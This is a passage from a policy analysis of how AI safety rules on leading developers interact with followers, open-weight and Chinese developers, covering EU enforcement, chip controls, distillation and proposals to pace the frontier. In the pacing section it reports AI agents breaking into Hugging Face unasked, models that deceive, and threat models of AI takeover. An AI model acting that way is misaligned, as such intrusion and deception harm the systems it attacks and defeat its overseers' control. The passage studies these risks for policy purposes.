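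European customers are adopting Chinese models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent by switching to DeepSeek-V3, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. It attributes part of the shift to the American government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which convinced European companies that they could lose an American supplier overnight. An export control, rather than a safety duty, therefore stopped a leader's sales and sent some of its customers to followers.

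EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on their own secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry that some businesses adopt "open-source" software without realising how heavily it relies on Chinese AI.

Measures against DeepSeek in 2025 show that governments have much more control over an AI service than over downloadable model weights. In January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority, in reply to its questions, that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and in June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove it in Germany. Italians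 and Germans could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator objected, changed its privacy policy, and restored the downloads in April. So a Chinese developer will sometimes comply with foreign rules to keep a market. But these were privacy rules, which are easier to satisfy than a duty to test a model for catastrophic risks and reduce them.

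### The Brussels effect and its limits

EU rules often change what companies do elsewhere, because following one strict standard everywhere is simpler than making a separate product for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Her 2020 book of that name gives five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, strict rules, customers who can't move away to avoid the rules, and a product that is costly to vary by country.

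Europe has a large market. Ritchie and colleagues say that Britain lacks Europe's power to shape markets, so a developer could more easily avoid a strict British rule by leaving.

The last condition holds for some safety duties but not others. LeadCo trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests that model for hacking ability to comply with EU rules, it has the results for every other country too. Protecting the weights from theft also benefits every country. But LeadCo can switch filters or features on and off by country. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI regime to spread abroad, both through company practice and through other countries' laws.

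Open weights undermine the condition about customers, because Europeans can download a model whose developer ignores the AI Act without leaving Europe. A developer that earns nothing in Europe has no European profits to lose, so *s* in the formula above is zero. The Act still allows a fine of up to €15 million on a company with little revenue, but the company may have no money or property in the EU from which the Commission could collect it.

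The Act addresses part of this problem by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the European Union. Under Article 54, the representative must check that the developer has done its paperwork, keep the documents for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator a contact in Europe and early warning of possible violations, but not much power over a developer that never appoints anyone. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the requirement should cover Kimi K3 if the earlier estimate of its training compute is right.

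### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

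The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent theft of the models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request receives another one, and can then be fined.

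It isn't known whether any Chinese developer received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name the recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says the Commission won't publish a list because these are only simple requests for information. A Chinese developer that had ignored informal questions would fit the Commission's description, but it is a guess that one received a request.

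The follow-up that the Commission has made public concerns American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It may have chosen them simply because they had the incidents that made headlines, but the requests also fit the critics' complaint that regulators demand the most from the companies that are easiest to reach.

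A Commission spokesman said at a briefing in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). LeadCo would have to take that seriously, because it could comply the same day by switching off its European service. OpenCo could only take its files off Hugging Face, and anyone outside Europe who had already downloaded them could repost them.

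Open weights make enforcement easier in one respect. The AI Office can download OpenCo's model and test it without permission, whereas it needs LeadCo's cooperation to examine a closed model properly. But it can't easily check how a foreign developer trained the model. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results, which would be difficult even for a developer in California and harder for one in Beijing.

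By late November, the only reported steps were requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says critics had already complained about the pace and resources of enforcement. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will go further.

### The rules that Chinese developers face at home

Chinese developers are regulated at home, although American debate often treats foreign developers as unregulated. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so they have to follow China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Companies must use lawful training data, prevent illegal content and act on complaints. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules have no compute or revenue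 threshold, so they cover followers as well as leaders.

A 2024 technical document requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk. In sampled tests, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

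These rules are stricter than California's in one way, because a company must meet a standard before launching a public service, while California mostly requires it to publish and follow its own framework. But the 31 risks mainly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. The rules also apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer that publishes weights for people abroad to run is largely outside them, although foreign governments worry most about that kind of release.

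China has mostly issued guidance on catastrophic risk. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to whether models might deceive people, copy themselves, or be used to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's direction, discusses loss of control and weapons misuse at more length but is also not binding. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which include setting limits for severe risks.

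This may change. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The announcement doesn't settle whether developers will have to test for hacking or biological risks before publishing a model's weights.

Huxiu suggests that Beijing might also restrict exports of the most advanced weights if a Chinese developer signed up to EU rules and expanded in Europe. Such a restriction would reduce Europeans' access to those models far more than a European fine would. A Chinese developer therefore has to satisfy two governments that may want different things, and the Chinese government has much more power over it.

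### Lessons from carbon prices and mortgage lending

Economists have measured how much activity moves when only some producers face a rule. Their results are a useful check on claims that all of it will move, although neither comparison below fits AI well.

When one group of countries charges its factories for carbon emissions, some production may shift to countries that don't. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as

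leakage = increase in emissions abroad / reduction in emissions at home.

Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies, most of them simulations. Leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent and averaged 14 per cent. At that average, if Europe cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere would rise by about 14 tonnes, leaving a net cut of about 86. Where importers also had to pay for the carbon in their goods, average leakage fell to 6 per cent. Such a charge resembles a market-access rule because it depends on where a producer sells.

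Actual leakage may have been even smaller. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of it in trade data from the first years of the EU's carbon market. However, carbon prices were low and many factories received free permits, so the rule gave them little reason to move.

Customers can change AI models in an afternoon, while a steelworks costs billions to move and its steel is expensive to ship, which suggests that AI regulation would cause more leakage than a carbon price. But the state AI laws cost a large developer very little per customer, while a carbon price adds to the cost of every tonne of steel, which suggests less leakage. The most important difference is in how much harm the leakage does. Every tonne of carbon adds a little damage, so preventing 86 per cent of it is nearly as good as preventing all of it. Similarly, if LeadCo's filters turned away 100 extortionists and 14 of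 them found help from OpenCo, the filters would still have prevented most of the damage. But if the 100 wanted to make a pathogen, the 14 could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Mortgage lending in the United States is a closer match for FollowCo, the exempt American developer. After the financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules on banks but not on "shadow banks", which make loans without taking deposits. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018) found that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks cut their lending more in places where they faced more of the new regulatory pressure, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In the paper's model, regulation explains about 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth and better technology about 30 per cent.

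The 60 per cent is the share of the shadow banks' growth that came from regulation. It isn't a leakage rate, which would be the share of the banks' lost business that went to shadow banks. Still, the study shows that a rule on established firms can move a large part of a market to exempt competitors within eight years, without any established firm relocating.

However, a borrower gets the same money from either kind of lender, while a customer who leaves LeadCo for FollowCo usually gets a model some months behind. The banks also had to hold more capital against their loans, a cost that grew with every mortgage, whereas a safety framework or annual audit costs LeadCo about the same however many customers it has. Rules that slow every release or block many ordinary requests would be more like the capital requirements, because each customer would notice them and have a reason to switch.

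## What can rules on the leaders achieve before followers catch up?

Rules on the leaders can warn everyone else about a dangerous capability and keep it from most attackers for some months. How much harm that prevents depends on how fast defenders work. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an open-weight model nearly matched it at writing exploits. By then, some large software companies had fixed hundreds of flaws, but volunteer-run projects had fixed far fewer. Rules that slow the leaders' own progress but not their followers' reduce the lead that defenders need.

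### The case for a temporary lead

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with the critics that nobody can permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so Toner compares the problem to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

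Toner suggests that governments use the delay to prepare. The "adaptation buffer" is the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. In that time, a government could help power and water companies rework their security, or plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. To defend against biological weapons, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

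Rules on LeadCo can lengthen the buffer between when defenders learn of a capability and when most criminals get it, even if the law doesn't cover OpenCo, the open-weight developer. Safeguards on LeadCo's model keep the capability from most criminals until OpenCo catches up, and testing the model early lets defenders learn sooner what is coming.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, a hospital could deal with the threat of ransomware without using AI, by taking an old machine off the network, installing a security fix, or keeping backups that let it recover without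 paying.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also prefers resilience to nonproliferation, because nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. But it explains that governments neglect resilience because building it takes ordinary policymaking, which is slow, and because they find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. Governments could therefore end up using a leader-only rule as a substitute for building resilience, even though the rule was meant to give them time to build it.

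### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether defenders use the time before followers catch up. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so that the software industry would have time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The programme began with about 50 partners. About 150 more organisations from over 15 countries joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, so the programme reached very few of them.

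No law required any of this, and Glasswing depended on one company's choice. A legal duty to give defenders early access could also have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the other model that month with a big jump in hacking ability.

Partners who controlled their own code used the time to find flaws in it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The attention to software flaws also helped businesses without access to Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's new scanning product used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

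Few of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software, which companies everywhere build on and volunteers often maintain, had been fixed by May 22. The model had scanned over 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

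The count in November was worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These numbers understate how useful the effort was. Many findings have not been checked, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record covers only what Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects, not what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair quietly in their own products. Anthropic also says that some fixes go unrecorded because maintainers don't announce them. Still, 15 recorded fixes in about two months suggests that repair was falling far behind discovery.

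Too few people are available to check and repair the flaws that AI finds. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A rule that made leading developers search for flaws without paying anyone to repair them could easily make the backlog worse.

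Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, and the model did almost as well as Mythos Preview in the exploit tests that Blanco reported. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 got close on this one skill in about three months, though it remained weaker at long attacks.

The software industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws was barely fast enough. Researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before making it public, so that the maintainer can fix it. For a flaw found on May 22, that period ended on August 20, about a week before GLM-5.3 became available for download. Maintainers had no head start on flaws that Mythos Preview found in September, because GLM-5.3 was already available.

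Clearing the backlog did not completely protect a well-prepared defender. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws, but GLM-5.3 still turned new fixes for six later versions of Firefox into attacks. Faster updates would reduce this problem, but finding more bugs would not.

### Early warning for everyone else

Most organisations never used Mythos Preview, so the main benefit for them was early warning that it existed. AISI says the jumps in April prompted international warnings, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. Disclosure and testing rules would make such warnings less dependent on a company's goodwill.

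A warning is most useful when it includes a date. A hospital that applied AISI's lag of four to seven months to the April announcement would have expected criminals to have similar tools between August and November, which was about right. But AISI published that range only in July. Using AISI's measurements for most of 2025, which put the lag at six to ten months, the hospital would have expected the tools in October at the earliest and planned for too late a date. Regulators who want disclosure to work as a warning also need to keep measuring how far behind the followers are.

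Exempting followers from testing loses little information. New capabilities usually appear first at the leaders, so testing LeadCo's model reveals capabilities that nobody knew about. By the time FollowCo has a similar model six months later, testing it would mostly show that FollowCo has caught up.

Warnings matter even more in biology, where defences take longer to build. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, it wrote in its safety documentation that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner thought this forecast was clear enough to say that the buffer had already begun, without waiting for a follower to reproduce the ability or for an attack.

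How much notice defenders get under a rule depends on when the developer must report. The state laws tie the public report to a model's release, while Amodei's November proposal would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, a report at that point would have given defenders about seven more weeks of notice.

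Amodei's earlier plan, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also collect warnings from more companies than the state laws do. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It still wouldn't cover an efficient, low-budget follower.

Followers can learn from a published warning that a capability is possible. A regulator could limit this by collecting the details privately and publishing only what defenders need. For example, it could warn hospitals that a model can turn security fixes into attacks within two days, but keep the training method behind that skill confidential because it would mainly help rivals.

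### Proposals to slow the leaders

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that the main obstacle to pacing is that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Leicht divides pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits.

An input limit restricts the resources a company puts into improving its models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Leicht considers such limits easy to measure and agree on, but fairly easy to game. For instance, a company could sell computing power to a customer who used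 it to generate training data and sold the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid this.

A safety gate makes a developer meet a safety standard before going further, while a speed limit restricts how much progress it can make in a given time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence, and warns that a government with no plan ready will choose a cruder measure in a crisis, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

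Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. A government could slow AI down to let institutions keep up, without telling anyone how to make it safe. Leicht worries that defenders will still be "reeling from Mythos" when an open-source equivalent comes out.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons that have more to do with the leaders themselves. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits for companies in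 democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

The November essay turned this into principles for a law. One is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period. In Leicht's terms, the waiting period is a speed limit, and another of Amodei's principles, blocking models whose safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities, is a safety gate.

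Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called these steps experiments and said no incident caused the postponement. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

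BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. It is also slowing from a very fast pace. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

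### How much of the lead a wait would use

Suppose that followers kept to their present schedule and that every wait delayed the leaders by its full length. A lead of *L* days would then shrink, after *n* waits of *w* days each, to

*L* − *n* × *w*.

The table applies this to two lags. The best open-weight model trailed by 93 days on a general index in early December, and the lag in hacking is estimated at six to seven months.

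| Waits | What remains of a 93-day general lead | What remains of a 6–7 month cyber lead |
|---|---|---|
| One of 14 days | 79 days | About 5½ to 6½ months |
| One of 60–90 days | 3 to 33 days | About 3 to 5 months |
| Two of 60–90 days | None; followers ahead by 27 to 87 days | Almost nothing to 3 months |
| Three of 60–90 days | None; followers ahead by 87 to 177 days | One month at best; at worst, followers ahead by 3 months |

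On these assumptions, the leaders could stay ahead after one long wait but not after a series of them, unless only their lead in hacking mattered. Under Anthropic's version, the general lead would run out during the seventh wait.

The comparison is loose, however, because a wait restricts what a company does with a model internally, while the lag is measured between public releases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. A wait that began when training ended could therefore end before the model's planned release, without delaying it. The wait would instead delay the next model, but by less than its full length, since researchers could keep working with the help of the older model they already had.

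Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would actually delay AI progress. A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. So the delays add up, but much more slowly than in the table. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of something that has never happened.

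If followers didn't slow down, a two-month delay would leave about a month of a 93-day lead, and a delay of three and a half to five months would use up all of it. The lead over China alone may be longer. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which would leave between one and eight and a half months at the second milestone. Amodei also says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long delay would have to bind all of them, or the one that waited would fall behind.

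In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November.

Followers would probably slow down too, which would make all these estimates too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That implies Chinese developers would move at a third to two-thirds of their usual speed with no new American work to copy. At that rate, even a complete halt of 60 to 90 days would shorten the lead by only 20 to 60 days, leaving 33 to 73 of the 93 days.

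Whether pacing helps defenders also depends on whether followers slow down. Suppose LeadCo would gain a new hacking ability in March and OpenCo would match it in September, giving defenders six months to prepare. If a rule delays LeadCo until May and OpenCo still matches it in September, defenders have only four months. If OpenCo is delayed until November because it had less to copy, defenders still have six months and everyone has had longer to prepare. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview avoids the problem, because defenders can start work as soon as the leader has the ability. Early access for defenders is therefore a safer choice against misuse than a limit on speed.

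### When the danger is at the leaders

Pacing makes more sense when the danger is that a company will lose control of its own model. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't extend to this risk, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. The risk is greatest at the companies with the most capable models, so followers matter less at first. A rule requiring OpenAI to contain its agents better would have been worth having in July, whatever Moonshot was doing.

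Once followers reach the leaders' level, delaying the leaders helps only if they used the time to learn something that makes later models safer too. Amodei thinks they would. The September essay says a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. It says today's models can deceive and carry out attacks, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

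But a year or two is longer than the lead Amodei describes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, the risk of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent at full speed, and about 40 per cent if American companies slow down as much as they can while staying ahead of China. Someone who believes the risks are that high can support a domestic slowdown and still consider it badly inadequate.

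Because the leaders can slow down only briefly before followers catch up, the timing matters. The AI Futures Project points out that most of the delay from a fixed cap on research computing comes early, when models are relatively weak. Delay is worth more later, because the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. But a government that waits for the right moment might recognise it too late. Slowing down early could also leave the leaders further ahead in the end, if they use the time to improve their security. It is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a theft would wipe out their lead at once.

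A waiting period partly solves the timing problem, because it slows developers only slightly while AI contributes little to AI research, and slows them more as that contribution grows. The AI Futures Project expects people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development to find a waiting period acceptable, since they would expect it to hardly slow anyone down.

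## Can the rules be extended to followers, open-weight and foreign developers?

Governments can extend the rules to most developers not now covered, but they will need different tools for different groups. Duties based on what a model can do would cover American followers. Chip controls slow Chinese developers but don't make them more careful. Only the Chinese government, alone or under an international agreement, could reliably make a Chinese developer test a model before publishing its weights. Nobody can retrieve published weights once others have copied them.

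| Route | Developers it reaches | Who enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and distillation | Mostly Chinese ones | Export officials, and AI companies that police their own accounts | Lost chip and cloud sales |
| Base duties on measured capability | Any that cooperates or wants to sell in the market | Regulators and testing institutes | Tests and later releases |
| Act where people use models | Those with business or government customers | Cloud companies, hosting sites and buyers | Less privacy and choice for honest users |
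| Agree internationally | All, if their governments join | Governments and inspectors | Concessions to rival states |

### Restricting chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the early rules made too little allowance for what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a speed that manufacturers could understate or adjust after the sale.

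The policy has not tightened steadily since then. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that officials will find it hard to audit how buyers use those chips in China.

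In May the department's export bureau, BIS (2026), reminded suppliers that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even outside China. But Chinese developers could still rent such chips. The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

According to BIS's announcement, a rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop companies from getting round the export controls in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.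 "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, which KIberblick equates to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

That many chips can train a good model, but not a frontier model quickly. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of *C* FLOP on 750 chips would then take

*C* / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds.

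Kimi K2, at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would take almost five months to train, and Kimi K3, at the earlier estimate of 1.2 to 1.5 × 10^25, would take 15 to 19 months. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. A developer could therefore rent chips at several separate centres for experiments, but it would struggle to split one large training run between them.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers, so an operator can't buy chips for a Japanese client and then rent them to a Chinese one without a licence. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for any operator that needs Nvidia's next chips. The word "knows" weakens the rule, because a developer can rent through an intermediary that hides the real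 customer. Chips can also be smuggled. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

### What the chip rules have achieved

The November rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing and its release interval doubled to a year, as insiders reportedly expect, Kimi K4 would not appear until around mid-2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both Washington and their American rivals.

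A longer interval would matter even if Moonshot's next model were as close to the leaders on release day as the last one. If a model is *r* months behind when it comes out, and its successor arrives *T* months later, its average lag in between is

*r* + *T* / 2.

If *r* is 2 months, roughly the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, raising *T* from 6 to 12 months increases the average lag from 5 to 8 months. The lag of the best open-weight model across all developers would grow by less, because other developers would release models in the meantime.

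Sceptics can point out that Kimi K3 came close to the leaders after almost four years of chip controls. But if Moonshot needed rented Nvidia chips to build it, Kimi K3 is evidence that the controls leaked, not that Chinese developers can do without American chips. LongCat 2.0 is better evidence for the sceptics. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released it in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By the end of that month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so the ranking doesn't show that LongCat matched the leaders.

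Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, so China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed. Sanctioning a few companies by name would therefore be pointless. The number of companies is a weaker objection to chip controls, because a national shortage affects all of them, and splitting a limited supply among dozens of developers leaves less for each.

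Chinese companies are already adapting. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and that Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Renting in Europe is only a limited help because the new rule applies there too. Chinese chips may help more in the long run, but Anthropic sees little evidence that they will catch up. It cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

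Chip controls can give defenders more time before OpenCo, the foreign open-weight developer, catches up, but they don't require OpenCo to test anything. A developer short of chips might even do less safety testing to save them. The controls also do nothing about FollowCo, the exempt American developer.

### Cutting off distillation

Leaders can slow followers that rely on distillation by controlling who gets their models' answers. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the company was closing accounts used for distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Chhabra put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. If so, distillation halved the lead, a larger effect than Lambert's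 analysis suggests. The estimate comes from a company that wants action against the practice.

When only one or two companies defend their models against copying, followers mostly switch to copying other companies' models. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. After Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, according to a Reuters report that Constantin summarises. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had still slowed its work. If Google and Meta tightened their defences too, Moonshot could turn to American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, because Amazon can't cut off access to it by closing accounts. Moonshot would then be learning from a model about six months behind the best.

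Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for American labs to share information about them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. American courts have little power over a company in Beijing, so such a law would work mainly through sanctions and the intermediaries that sell access. Stricter identity checks would also delay honest customers, and hiding a model's reasoning would make its mistakes harder for them to find.

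### Testing any model that is capable enough

A government could instead drop the compute and revenue tests and regulate any model that can do something dangerous. The rules would then cover FollowCo as soon as its model could break into company networks, however little FollowCo had spent on training.

Anthropic published its position in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Amodei, who wrote the statement, opposes such a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asks for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, and would apply to open and closed models from any country. Less capable models, such as those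 from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks tests should establish whether open-weight models are more dangerous, so that the law doesn't have to assume it.

A regulator would need a cheap way to decide which models to test fully. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost under $500 in computing, though the experts' time would cost much more. The regulator could screen every notable new model this way and reserve the full tests for those that did well. It would have to keep some tasks secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to fail them.

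A capability test can't entirely replace the compute threshold, because someone could steal a model before it is tested, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns. A law could use both triggers, requiring developers to secure a model during training if it exceeds the compute threshold and imposing duties at release if tests show it is capable enough. FollowCo would have only the release duties, which matter most for preventing misuse.

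### Testing without the developer's help

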